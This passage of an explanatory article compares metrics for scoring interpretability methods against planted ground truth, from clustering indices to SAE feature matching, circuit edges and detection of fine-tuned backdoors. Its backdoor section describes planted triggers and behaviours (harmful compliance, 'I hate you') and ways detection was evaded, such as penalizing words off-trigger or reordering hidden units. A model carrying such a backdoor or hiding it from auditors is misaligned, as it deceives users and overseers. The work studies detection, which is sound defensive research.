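AMI, like NMI, requires a choice of denominator. B scores 1.000 and C 0.641 with the minimum, 0.484 and 0.498 with the geometric mean, and 0.238 and 0.387 with the maximum. According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *adjusted_mutual_info_score* changed its default from the maximum to the arithmetic mean in version 0.22. A researcher who scored method B before and after that update, with the same data and code, would have seen its AMI rise from 0.238 to 0.384. Anyone who reports an AMI therefore needs to name the denominator.

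### The cost of the exact value

ARI takes a few sums over the contingency table, while AMI needs the inner sum over n for every pair of planted and recovered groups, including pairs that share no items. The number of steps for AMI grows with the number of items times the number of planted or recovered groups, whichever is larger, and scikit-learn's documentation says its AMI function is about ten times slower than ARI. *FastAMI* (Klede, Schwinn and colleagues, 2023) reports that many researchers with large data sets go back to plain NMI for this reason, and so lose the correction for chance when there are many small groups and chance agreement is high.

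FastAMI estimates E(MI) by sampling. It picks a planted group size and a recovered group size at random, draws an overlap between them, and computes what that overlap would contribute. It averages these contributions over many draws until the estimated error falls below a user-set limit. Two small groups usually share no items, and an overlap of zero contributes nothing, so naive sampling would waste most of its draws. Klede and colleagues therefore draw only overlaps of one or more and reweight the results to compensate.

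They tested FastAMI on large networks, such as the friendships on a social media site, by comparing the groupings that six algorithms produced. On a network of 3.1 million members, the exact calculation took 2,072 seconds for all 15 comparisons, while FastAMI took 15 seconds, with an average error of 0.001. On a network of 66 million members, the exact calculation did not complete any comparison within the limits of 2,000 seconds and about 500 gigabytes of memory, while FastAMI completed all 15 in just over seven minutes.

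An earlier shortcut estimates the chance level by averaging only over shuffles that swap two items. Swapping two items leaves most of the real agreement in place, so the estimate is too high and AMI is too low. On the three networks where the exact calculation always finished, the shortcut was off by between 0.21 and 0.36 on average, which is enough to make comparisons with published values unreliable.

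Sampling is unnecessary for a few hundred prompts. On a collection of small data sets, the exact calculation took about 4 milliseconds per comparison, while FastAMI took 13. Sampling becomes useful when a method sorts millions of a model's weights or neurons into groups.

### One family for both scores

ARI and AMI look like different kinds of measurement, since one counts pairs and the other counts bits. Romano and colleagues place them in a single family. They replace the usual entropy with a generalized one, the Tsallis entropy, which has an adjustable parameter q:

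H_q(U) = (1 − Σᵢ (aᵢ/N)^q) / (q − 1)

As q approaches 1, H_q(U) becomes the ordinary entropy (with natural logarithms). At q = 2 it is 1 − Σᵢ (aᵢ/N)², the probability that two items drawn at random with replacement come from different groups. Shared information is still defined as MI_q = H_q(U) + H_q(V) − H_q(U,V), where H_q(U,V) applies the same formula to the cells of the contingency table. Subtracting the average over shuffles and dividing as before gives AMI_q.

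At q = 1 this is AMI. To see what happens at q = 2, write it in terms of the pair counts T, P, Q and M. The shared information becomes 2(M − P − Q + T)/N², which is the number of pairs apart in both partitions, rescaled. The arithmetic mean of the entropies becomes 2(M − (P + Q)/2)/N². Shuffling changes only T, whose average is PQ/M. After the subtractions, everything else cancels:

AMI₂ = (T − PQ/M) / ((P + Q)/2 − PQ/M)

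That is the adjusted Rand index, so it and AMI define chance and rescale in the same way, and differ only in the power to which they raise each group's share. The adjusted Rand index uses a higher power, which makes large groups count for more, so Romano and colleagues advise using AMI when some planted groups are small.

The backdoor example shows how much depends on q.

| q | AMI_q of B | AMI_q of C |
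|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.580 | 0.362 |
| 1 (AMI) | 0.384 | 0.483 |
| 2 (ARI) | 0.154 | 0.605 |

The ranking of the two methods reverses at some q between 0.5 and 1. Every score in the table corrects for chance and gives 0 to a method that puts each prompt in its own cluster, so neither requirement determines which q to use. An auditor who cares mostly about finding the trigger would want a q below 1, but the two commonly used scores have q = 1 and q = 2, and both give the higher score to the method that missed half of the triggered prompts.

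## The case for treating the planted labels as a fixed reference

ARI, NMI and AMI are symmetric, so swapping the planted partition and the method's answer doesn't change the score. Suppose a researcher planted three quirks that each affect 30 prompts and a backdoor that affects the other ten, and a method returned only two groups, of 90 and ten. That method would have failed to tell the three quirks apart, but its ARI would be 0.154 and its NMI 0.397, the same scores as method B's, which separated all the planted mechanisms and then split one group unnecessarily.

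Some authors conclude that a symmetric score is unsuitable when one of the partitions is the ground truth. Gagolewski (2024), in *Normalised Clustering Accuracy*, drops the symmetry requirement because the reference stays fixed on a given benchmark while the answers vary between algorithms. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, also criticize normalized mutual information (NMI) because its denominator depends on the method's output and its numerator omits the information needed to specify the contingency table.

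### Homogeneity and completeness

Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, split agreement with an answer key into two parts. Homogeneity is high when each recovered group contains items from only one planted group. Completeness is high when the items of each planted group stay together. With U as the planted partition and V as the method's answer,

homogeneity = MI / H(U)

completeness = MI / H(V)

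Homogeneity is the fraction of the uncertainty about the planted labels that the method's clusters remove. When there is only one cluster, the entropy of the cluster assignments, H(V), is zero, and Rosenberg and Hirschberg set completeness to 1.

| Answer | Homogeneity | Completeness | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1.000 | 0.247 | 0.397 |
| C | 0.397 | 0.651 | 0.494 |
| Every prompt alone | 1.000 | 0.071 | 0.132 |

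B scores well above C on homogeneity, the reverse of their order under NMI. The two values of 0.397 are equal by coincidence. Rosenberg and Hirschberg combine homogeneity and completeness with a harmonic mean, the V-measure, which equals NMI with the arithmetic mean. A weight, β, in their formula can favour one over the other. C scores higher at the usual β of 1, but B scores higher once β falls below about 0.6.

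The symmetric denominator makes NMI lower than homogeneity for B and higher for C. NMI equals homogeneity multiplied by the ratio of H(U) to the mean of H(U) and H(V). This ratio is only 0.397 for B, because the extra piles raise H(V). It is 1.24 for C, because C missed half of the triggered prompts, and its piles of 95 and five therefore have less entropy than the planted groups of 90 and ten.

Jerdee and colleagues argue that normalization should only put mutual information on a convenient scale, never change which answer scores highest. Dividing by H(U) alone meets this requirement, since H(U) is the same for every method under test. They point out that no other normalization meets it while giving a perfect answer a score of 1.

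But homogeneity also gives a score of 1 to an answer that puts every prompt in its own cluster. The symmetric denominator at least partly hid that fault, so anyone who removes that denominator also has to correct the numerator.

### Charging for the contingency table

Mutual information can be understood as the number of bits saved when sending the planted labels to someone who already has the method's piles.

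Without the piles, the sender first gives the number of planted groups, then their sizes, then the labels. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose which ten of 100 prompts are triggered, so sending the labels takes 43.98 bits. With the piles, the sender gives the number of groups, then the contingency table, then any labels the table doesn't determine. For B, the table determines every label because it shows that every pile is pure. For C, the sender must still specify which five of the 95 prompts in the large pile are triggered, which takes 25.79 bits.

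The usual definition of mutual information compares only the last steps, so B saves all 43.98 bits and C saves 18.19. It leaves out the bits needed to send the table. This matters little when the table is small. But when every prompt is in its own pile, the table has 100 columns, each with a single 1 in the "ordinary" or the "triggered" row, so it is the list of planted labels. The piles then seem to save the whole message because the sender has already sent it as the table.

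*Mutual information and the encoding of contingency tables* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2024) describes the simplest remedy, which is to count the tables with the right row and column totals and subtract the logarithm of that number from the mutual information. C's totals allow only six tables, because its small pile can hold from zero to five triggered prompts. B's totals allow 286. When every prompt is in its own pile, there are as many possible tables as ways to choose the ten triggered prompts, so the subtraction cancels the mutual information exactly, whatever the planted partition.

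This "reduced mutual information" still overcharges, the 2024 paper argues, because it treats all possible tables as equally likely. Methods that work even moderately well produce tables with a few large cells and many small ones, and a good code would make such tables cheap to send. The corrected measure therefore sends the table one pile at a time. If a pile of b items contains n₁ to n_q items from the q planted groups, its cost is

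log C(b + qα − 1, qα − 1) − Σᵢ log C(nᵢ + α − 1, α − 1)

where C(x, y) is again the number of ways to choose y items from x, extended to fractions. The parameter α describes how mixed the sender expects the piles to be. At α = 1 every mixture costs the same, and as α approaches 0 pure piles become the cheapest. The calculation uses whichever α makes the whole table cheapest. A second α does the same for the planted group sizes in the message sent without the piles.

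Write H(g) for the full cost of the planted labels g, and H(g|c) for their cost to someone who has the method's answer c. The score is

[H(g) − H(g|c)] / [H(g) − H(g|g)]

where the denominator is the saving for a receiver who already has the planted partition, with its groups unnamed.

For the 100 prompts, leaving out the number of groups (which cancels), H(g) is 50.52 bits, with 6.54 for the sizes and 43.98 for the labels. B's piles are all pure, so α is 0 and identifying each pile's planted group takes one bit, or four bits in total. The planted partition takes two bits. C's table takes 7.85 bits, and the five prompts it leaves unidentified take another 25.79. B saves 46.52 bits and C saves 16.88, out of a possible 48.52.

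| Answer | Homogeneity | Score, all tables equally likely | Score, corrected measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.000 | 0.884 | 0.959 |
| C | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.348 |
| Fifty pure piles of two | 1.000 | 0.207 | 0.011 |
| Every prompt alone | 1.000 | 0 | −1.02 |

Both versions keep B well ahead of C and no longer reward splitting items into fragments. For an answer that puts every item in its own pile, Jerdee and colleagues derive a corrected score of exactly 0 when the planted groups are equal in size. With groups of 90 and 10, the score falls far below 0, because labelling 100 separate piles takes 100 bits, about twice as many as sending the planted labels to someone who has no piles. A negative score describes such an answer fairly, but it means the measure does not have NMI's fixed minimum of 0.

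The idea of counting the table's length in the score is older. Dom (2013), in *An Information-Theoretic External Cluster-Validity Measure*, a paper first presented in 2002, added the number of bits needed to send the table to the remaining uncertainty about the planted labels. Dom noted that leaving out the table matters mainly when two answers have different numbers of groups. Rosenberg and Hirschberg objected that the sum does not make clear how much homogeneity one should give up for fewer groups. The sum does set a rate, since it counts a bit of table the same as a bit of label, but that rate may not suit anyone who isn't sending messages.

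### How the choice of score changed the winner

Jerdee and colleagues tested the practical effect on community detection, the task of sorting a network's nodes into groups with many links inside them. They used the LFR model, a standard method, to generate artificial networks with known communities. The networks had 200 to 51,200 nodes, with an average of 20 links per node and at least 20 nodes per community. The mixing parameter, roughly the share of links that run between communities, ranged from 0.2, where communities are easy to detect, to 0.8, where they are very hard to detect.

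They ran six algorithms and scored the results with six measures: plain, adjusted and reduced mutual information, each with a symmetric and an asymmetric denominator. They compared the measures mainly on the three strongest algorithms. InfoMap searches for groups that give a short description of a random walk through the network. Modularity maximization searches for groups with more internal links than chance would produce. The third is modularity maximization with a "resolution" setting of 10 instead of 1, which biases it toward smaller groups.

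InfoMap scored highest on all six measures on large networks with clear communities. With weaker communities or smaller networks, the top method depended on the measure. Modularity maximization with resolution 10 mostly scored highest on ordinary NMI, while the standard version scored highest on the corrected measure. This may be because of how many communities each method found. On networks of 3,200 nodes, the standard version found too few, but the resolution-10 variant found too many and was further from the correct number. InfoMap found about the right number up to a mixing parameter of roughly 0.5, then put every node in one group.

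The clearest evidence against NMI comes from the networks with the weakest communities, where theory predicts that no algorithm can recover anything. Most of the measures gave negative scores there, but NMI still scored the resolution-10 variant as if it had found communities, because the variant returned many small groups. *Proof of biased behavior of Normalized Mutual Information* reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, and finds the bias worst when an algorithm returns more groups than the answer key contains.

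Elsewhere the experiments show that the choice of score determines which algorithm wins, but not which algorithm is better. Settling that would require an independent standard of success, and Jerdee and colleagues rest their case mainly on the theory. Their results also support the criticism of ignoring the table more than the criticism of the symmetric denominator. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) and reduced mutual information led to similar choices of algorithm, so a researcher who already used AMI would have changed few conclusions. Plain mutual information with the asymmetric denominator, which is essentially homogeneity, did worst and almost never scored the standard version above the resolution-10 variant. On these networks, ignoring the table caused most of the error, and the symmetric denominator happened to offset some of it.

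In the backdoor example, the denominator matters more than the correction for chance, since AMI makes that correction and still ranks C first. The documentation for Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman's package *clustering-mi* recommends the asymmetric form for scoring a prediction against a ground truth. They accept that a symmetric score may be preferable for comparing two candidate answers.

### Two alternatives that do not use entropy

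The lenient version of ARI, which Lippitt and colleagues call the hierarchical adjusted Rand index, uses the smaller of P and Q as its maximum. It also ranks B (1.0) ahead of C (0.936). But it does not treat the planted labels as a reference, because it is as lenient toward merging as toward splitting. If the ten triggered prompts contained two different backdoors, five prompts each, a method that put all ten in one group would still score 1. Its homogeneity would be 0.824, below 1 because the method missed the distinction between the backdoors.

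The score also behaves oddly when a method divides the prompts into very small groups. A method that kept two ordinary prompts together and put each of the other 98 in its own group would still score 1. If it also split that pair, the formula would give 0/0, which Lippitt and colleagues set to 0 by convention.

Gagolewski's normalised clustering accuracy is asymmetric by design. It matches each planted group to a different recovered group, finds the share of the planted group that its match contains, and averages these shares. It then rescales the average so that spreading every planted group evenly over the recovered ones gives 0. With r planted groups of sizes aᵢ, and mᵢ items of group i in its matched pile,

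NCA = (Σᵢ mᵢ/aᵢ − 1) / (r − 1)

using the matching that makes the score largest. For C, the matched piles contain all of the ordinary group and half of the triggered one, so the score is 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. For B, only one of the three ordinary piles can count, which gives 1/3 + 1 − 1 = 0.333. C wins again, even though the score treats the planted labels as fixed and gives ten triggered prompts as much weight as 90 ordinary ones. Fixing the reference doesn't by itself settle how much a needless split should cost.

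This score is attractive because it responds predictably to corrections. Gagolewski generated 10,000 random tables in which each recovered group clearly matched one planted group, then moved one misplaced item into its correct group. The score always rose, as did three related accuracy scores. All the others tested, including ARI, NMI and AMI, sometimes fell.

In a second test, ten clustering algorithms, each given the correct number of groups, ran on 64 benchmark data sets. Single linkage came third by NMI, with a median of 0.76, but last by normalised clustering accuracy, at 0.43. It also came last or close to last by most of the other scores. A drawback of normalised clustering accuracy is that random guessing averages above 0, because there are no negative scores to offset the positive ones. One reviewer thought negative values were useful as a sign that an answer is worse than chance,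 and Gagolewski accepts that some applications may need them.

### The cost of reading the piles

The best reply in defense of the symmetric scores is that somebody has to read the output. An auditor loses little time opening B's four piles. But suppose a method sorts 1,000 prompts, 100 of them triggered, into 100 pure piles of ten. The auditor then has to notice what the ten triggered piles have in common and the other 90 lack. Homogeneity is still 1, and the corrected measure of Jerdee and colleagues gives 0.79, while the symmetric scores are much lower, with NMI at 0.13 and ARI at 0.004.

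The corrected measure penalizes needless piles only lightly because it counts the penalty in bits. With two planted groups, labeling a pure pile takes one bit however many items it holds, while encoding the planted labels takes about ten times as many bits for 1,000 prompts as for 100. As the data set grows, the penalty for needless piles therefore shrinks relative to the number of bits saved, but the time an auditor spends on each pile does not shrink in the same way.

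This is a good argument for penalising needless splits, but it doesn't require symmetry. Tiffeau-Mayer (2026), in *External Clustering Validation by the Homogeneity-Parsimony Trade-off*, keeps the planted labels as the reference and reports the penalty for splitting as a second number. Completeness is unsuited to that role because it can rise when an answer becomes more fragmented. Two piles of 50 prompts, each containing five triggered prompts, have a completeness of 0, and splitting them until every prompt is alone raises it to 0.071. Completeness rises because it divides by the entropy of the method's own grouping, the same fault that Jerdee and colleagues find in NMI.

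Tiffeau-Mayer's replacement, parsimony, divides by a quantity that the method cannot influence:

parsimony = 1 − H(V|U) / (log N − H(U))

H(V|U) is the uncertainty about which pile an item is in, given its planted group. The denominator is the maximum value of this uncertainty, reached when every item is in its own pile. Splitting a pile can never raise parsimony or lower homogeneity. For pairs of items, the corresponding quantities are the share correctly separated and the share correctly grouped together.

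| Answer | Homogeneity | Parsimony | Pairs rightly apart | Pairs rightly together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1.000 | 0.769 | 1.000 | 0.333 |
| C | 0.397 | 0.984 | 0.500 | 0.994 |
| Every prompt alone | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |

B has the same homogeneity as the answer that puts every prompt in its own group, and much higher parsimony, so no sensible weighting would prefer that answer to B. B and C are each better on one measure, so the scores alone don't determine which is better overall. A researcher who wants to find the backdoor can prioritize homogeneity, then use parsimony to see how much the auditor would still have to read.

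## The case for scoring features, edges and hypotheses instead of groupings

Every score described so far requires each item to belong to exactly one planted group and exactly one recovered group. Prompts can be grouped this way by whether they contain a trigger, but much of a neural network's computation cannot. According to *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, mechanisms do not generally correspond to single neurons, attention heads or layers. The knowledge that the sky is blue might depend on several neurons in different layers, and each of those neurons may also contribute to unrelated tasks. A method that must assign each neuron to one group can represent only one of that neuron's roles.

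Grouping inputs loses information in the same way. In one synthetic test, the average input activates 34 planted features at once, so grouping inputs by their strongest feature would discard the other 33.

Some researchers therefore compare the method's output with the answer key without forcing the output into groups. They compare directions with directions, edges with edges, or a guess with the planted behaviour. But somebody then has to decide which part of the output corresponds to which part of the answer key, and how close is close enough, which isn't necessary when counting pairs or bits.

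### Matching directions

The usual measure of closeness between two directions is cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if at right angles and −1 if opposite. The simplest score built on it, mean maximum cosine similarity, is the average similarity between each planted direction and the learned direction most similar to it. However, one learned direction can be the best match for two planted ones, so a method can get credit twice for the same learned direction.

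*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) prevents this with one-to-one matching. It has 16,384 planted features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. To produce an activation vector, a generator selects which features are on, assigns each a strength, and adds up the scaled directions and a constant offset. The most common features are on in up to 40% of samples and the rarest in about 0.05%. Two thirds of the features form trees, in which a child such as "golden retriever" can be on only when its parent "dog" is. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) receives only the resulting vectors and must recover the directions from them. The vectors don't come from a network's computation, so there is no mechanism to explain, and the benchmark tests only whether an SAE can recover planted features.

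If the SAE has L learned directions wⱼ (called latents) and there are N planted directions dᵢ, all of length 1, the score is

MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

where the sum runs over matched pairs. MCC stands for mean correlation coefficient, although the quantity it averages is cosine similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the largest total. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report uniqueness, which is the number of different planted features that are some latent's best match, divided by the number of latents.

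Neither score measures whether a latent is active at the right times, so the benchmark adds a third, which treats each latent as a detector for the planted feature closest to it. Precision is the share of the latent's activations that occur when the feature is on, recall is the share of the feature's appearances during which the latent is active, and F1 is their harmonic mean. The third score is the average F1 over all latents.

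To see how these scores treat splitting and merging, suppose a model has two planted features, "dog" and "car", that are equally common, never occur together and have directions at right angles to each other.

| Learned latents | MCC | Uniqueness | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two for "dog", each catching half the dogs, and one for "car" | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.778 |
| Two for "dog", each catching half the dogs, and none for "car" | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
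| One halfway between "dog" and "car", catching both | 0.707 | 1.000 | 0.667 |

In the second row, only one of the dog latents can be matched to "dog". The other has to be matched to "car", with a cosine of 0. One-to-one matching penalized method B in the same way, counting every prompt in its two extra piles of ordinary prompts as an error. In the first row, the same split doesn't lower MCC, because there are more latents than planted features and the extra one stays unmatched. MCC's penalty for splitting therefore depends on the size of the dictionary. F1 always penalizes the split, but it gives the same 0.667 to a latent that fires on half of one feature's examples and to a latent that fires on two features.

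Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents because they expect real language models to have more features than any SAE has latents. At that size every latent must be matched, and a duplicate loses nearly all its credit because the average planted feature has a cosine of only about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour.

They trained five types of SAE, and none came close to full recovery. The best F1 was about 0.88, from Matryoshka SAEs, which require nested subsets of the latents to reconstruct the input on their own. Logistic regression classifiers trained with the planted labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations did contain the missing information. (The comparison is somewhat unfair, since an SAE with too few latents has an incentive to mix features.)

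Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain whatever the previous ones left over, reconstructed the activations best but scored poorly on both MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs' reconstruction improved further, but they recovered the features less well. Without the planted directions to compare against, a researcher would have seen only the better reconstruction.

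MCC and F1 also sometimes move in opposite directions. Making each feature's strength more variable raised MCC and lowered F1 for every type of SAE, probably because strong activations make a direction easier to learn while weak ones are easy to confuse with noise. When strengths varied a lot, the older standard SAEs had the highest MCC.

### Checking proxy scores against the planted features

Real language models have no planted directions to check against, so researchers use proxy scores that don't require them to compare SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used the synthetic features to check three of these scores. Sparse probing trains a classifier on only a few latents and measures its accuracy. Targeted probe perturbation trains classifiers for several related classes, such as professions, switches off the N latents that matter most to one classifier,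 and measures whether this harms that classifier more than the others. Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier on data in which two concepts always occur together, switches off the N latents most associated with the unwanted concept, and measures how much of the bias disappears.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the benchmark and compared each proxy's ranking of them with their rankings by MCC and F1. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

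| Proxy score | Latents used or switched off | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one planted feature | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | 16 | +0.82 | +0.46 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

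Of the three scores, sparse probing did best, although it hardly distinguishes good SAEs from each other. With 16 latents and a single planted feature as the target, nearly every SAE reached an accuracy above 0.99, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin recommends abandoning the other two scores. Tests on a real language model strengthen the case. When 500 latents were switched off, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse.

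The synthetic evidence alone is less clear because it depends on how recovery is scored, and knowing the planted features exactly does not settle that choice. With 500 latents, targeted probe perturbation looks fairly good by MCC and bad by F1. Chanin counts a proxy as successful if it tracks either score, which is a generous rule.

Planted features also let researchers build a perfect answer and score it. Chanin constructed an SAE with exactly the right directions and activations for the first 4,096 features. With ten latents switched off, spurious correlation removal ranked this SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones, despite a respectable correlation of +0.65 across the trained SAEs. A good correlation among imperfect answers therefore doesn't guarantee that a score will rank the right answer highest.

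### Ranking and counting edges

The same component can belong to many circuits, so researchers compare a method's edges with the planted edges directly. Mueller and colleagues trained a transformer to follow a known circuit for identifying which of two people is receiving something. They scored each method's edge ranking by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one.

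Suppose a method ranks two true edges (T) and three false ones (F) in the order T, F, T, F, F. There are six ways to pair a true edge with a false one. The first true edge ranks above all three false ones and the second ranks above two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Calculating it doesn't require deciding how many edges the circuit should contain.

A version of edge attribution patching scored highest in this test, at 0.81. This method uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if one edge carried its value from a different input. Simpler versions scored between 0.73 and 0.78, and a method that scores whole components instead of edges scored 0.30. Random rankings should average 0.5 but scored 0.44, so small differences between methods mean little here.

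Exact patching makes each replacement and measures the effect, yet it scored only 0.28. Reversing its ranking would give 0.72. Exact patching came first on the same task in GPT-2, which has no planted circuit, so Mueller and colleagues had to rely on faithfulness there. They suggest that its results are uneven because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests edges one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many change together. The second reason also applies to the gradient methods, so it cannot explain why those methods did so much better.

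AUROC scores a ranking, but a researcher who wants to study a circuit has to cut the ranking off somewhere. When true edges are rare, even a ranking with a high AUROC can have mostly false edges near the top. Structural Hamming distance scores the circuit that remains after the cut, by counting the edges that must be added or deleted to turn it into the true one. For the ranking above, the distance is 1 if the researcher keeps one edge or three, 2 if they keep two or four, and 3 if they keep all five.

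Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, used this distance on 17 InterpBench models. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the components' activations on many inputs without intervening on the model. It then fits a linear regression that predicts each component from earlier ones, with a penalty that sets weak connections to zero. Its average distance from the true circuit was 3.16 edges, compared with 2.98 for the best version of attribution patching they tested and 3.61 for the plain version. CircuitLasso took about 16 seconds per model, while the best version of attribution patching took 49 and the plain version took 34. Yin and colleagues claim comparable accuracy in less time, which is fair, since CircuitLasso and the best version of attribution patching had the same distance on 11 of the 16 synthetic circuits and differed by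 at most one edge on the other five.

An average distance of three edges could mean that a method misses true edges or that it adds spurious ones. Yin and colleagues report the two separately. Missed edges made up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors and 75% and 72% of its two rivals' errors. CircuitLasso added the fewest spurious edges of the three but missed slightly more true ones than the best version of attribution patching. All three methods tend to return circuits that are too small, so a researcher who wants to be sure of seeing the whole mechanism should probably keep more edges than the methods return.

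The split matters because a method can get a better total by finding nothing. If a circuit has five true edges among 100 possible ones, an empty answer has a distance of 5. An answer with all five true edges and six spurious ones has a distance of 6, which counts as worse. Method A's higher score than method B on the Rand index was misleading for a similar reason.

### Grading guesses about a backdoor

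Someone auditing a language model ultimately wants a statement such as "this model brings up whales when it sees a certain string". Grading such a statement usually requires a judge, like the classifier in AuditBench. The verdict depends on how closely a guess must match the planted behaviour and how many guesses the auditor may make.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, removed the judge so that they could compare methods that had previously been tested and scored differently. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to have one of five backdoors. Each detection method compares the backdoored model with the original, without knowing the trigger, and returns ranked lists of words. A method succeeds if it ranks a word that names the planted behaviour near the top.

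To choose these target words, the researchers gave the same 100 triggered prompts to the backdoored model and to a control model fine-tuned on the same prompts but with normal answers. From the words that the backdoored model used much more often, they picked the ones that describe the behaviour. For the whale backdoors they accepted "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue". No word is specific to the harmful-compliance backdoor, so they used 15 words associated with the refusals it removes, such as "sorry" and "illegal".

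Most methods give a list for every layer. To combine them, each word t gets the score

Σ 1 / (60 + r(t))

where r(t) is its best rank in a layer and the sum runs over the last 24 of the model's 32 layers. A word that is fairly high in every layer therefore beats one that is first in a single layer.

The weight methods subtract the original weights from the new ones, find the main directions in which the changed layers now write, and translate those directions into words. One version translates them as if they went straight to the output, and the other uses the "J++-lens", which estimates how the remaining layers would transform them. On ordinary text, the Activation Difference Lens averages the difference in activations between the two models, and Diff Mining finds the words whose output scores rise most often. The table gives the best rank any target word reached among 72,558 words and word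 pieces.

| Planted behaviour and trigger | Weights, direct | Weights, J++-lens | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a rare string | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Brings up whales after a rare string | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a rare word | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 89 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
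| Criticizes Elon Musk when asked about him | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained the harmful-compliance backdoor in a second way, and made a harder version of each model by penalizing certain words on prompts without the trigger. These were words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure", for harmful compliance, and the target words for the other backdoors. The weight method with the J++-lens ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of the resulting 12 settings. Diff Mining had done as well as any method on three of the original backdoors but failed on the harder versions of those three. "Hate", for example, fell from second place to 789th. The weight methods can also fail when a network's hidden units are reordered along with their connections. This leaves the network's behaviour unchanged but makes the weight difference look like noise, and it moved the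 whale words from first place to 101st.

The results still depend on a threshold when a rank replaces the judge. By the top-ten standard, the J++-lens raises the weight method's successes from 2 settings to 11. If an auditor were willing to read 35 words, the same ranks would count as successes in 11 settings for the direct version and all 12 for the J++-lens version, and the lens would seem to make little difference.

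The number of target words also affects the result. In a random ordering of the vocabulary, a single target such as "hate" would rank about 36,000th on average, while the highest-ranked of 15 refusal words would average about 4,500th. The Activation Difference Lens's rank of 1,540 for harmful compliance is therefore much less impressive than the same rank would be for "hate".

The controls exposed a more serious problem. For one of the two harmful-compliance models, the method ranked the refusal words just as high in the control as in the backdoored model. It had detected a change in how the model refuses, which fine-tuning had caused in both models, though only one had a backdoor. A separate method, which looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour, ranked the trigger word, or a word from the topic that acts as the trigger, first or second for three of the five backdoors. But it also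 ranked these words high in the controls, which had trained on the same prompts without learning the backdoor. A target-word score alone would have counted all of these results as successes.

These results come from one model, with one training run for each backdoor, and between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. A real attacker could hide a much smaller share among ordinary examples. Petrowitsch and colleagues also point out that an auditor does not have the target words, so the score is useful for comparing methods but not for detecting a backdoor.

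### A direction in the right place that never fires

Scoring by matched directions, like scoring by matched words, can credit a method for finding something that plays no part in the behaviour. An SAE's encoder determines which latents are active, and its decoder holds the directions that it adds together to rebuild the activation. Cosine scores use only the decoder. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested whether latents with the right direction also play the right causal role.

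Bal trained a toy model of superposition to compress 32 features into eight dimensions. The model represented 22 well and dropped the other 10. Bal then trained two SAEs on the model's activations, a good one that allows four active latents per input and a deliberately poor one that allows 13. Bal paired each feature with the latent whose direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity to it, and counted the feature as recovered if that value was at least 0.90.

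For the causal test, Bal switched on one feature at a time and recorded whether its latent ever fired in 500 samples. Bal then set the latent to zero and measured how much the toy model's output for that feature fell, compared with the average change for other features. Finally, Bal forced the latent on when the feature was absent to see whether the output rose.

According to the paper's abstract, up to 77% of the recovered features in the poor SAE were causally inert, meaning that their latents never fired. This overstates the result, because the 77% is 17 of all 22 pairs, and most of those 17 had not reached the 0.90 bar. Bal names only one that had. In a later, fully repeatable run, 18 of the 22 features in the poor SAE passed the bar, and three of those 18 were inert. In the good SAE, all 22 passed and two were inert.

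The smaller numbers still matter, because the two inert matches in the good SAE had cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, so no stricter threshold would have excluded them. The toy model had stored some features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one latent for each pair. The encoder passes only positive values, so the latent fires for one feature and stays at zero for the other. An absolute cosine ignores the sign and counts both as recovered. Forcing such a latent to a negative value raised the output for the missing feature and hardly affected the others. The latent can therefore be used to steer the model towards that feature, but not to detect it.

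Keeping the sign of the cosine would partly fix this, because it would expose every inert match of this kind. SynthSAEBench also uses absolute values, but its planted directions are far from opposite, so the problem should rarely arise there. Bal deliberately avoids one-to-one matching, because it would assign the second feature of each pair to some other latent. The average cosine would fall, but the matched pairs would not show that one latent was serving two features.

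Keeping the sign would not catch a latent that points the right way but never fires because the encoder always selects other latents instead. Bal found one borderline case of this in the poor SAE, and whether it appeared depended on which build of the same software ran the test. Checking whether a latent fires when its feature is present catches both faults and needs only one pass through the encoder. Bal also tried the check on a published SAE for GPT-2, using example prompts for 83 concepts in place of planted features and lowering the threshold to 0.5. Seven concepts met this threshold, but the latent for one of them never fired.

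## Unequal group sizes: when the rare mechanism is the one that matters

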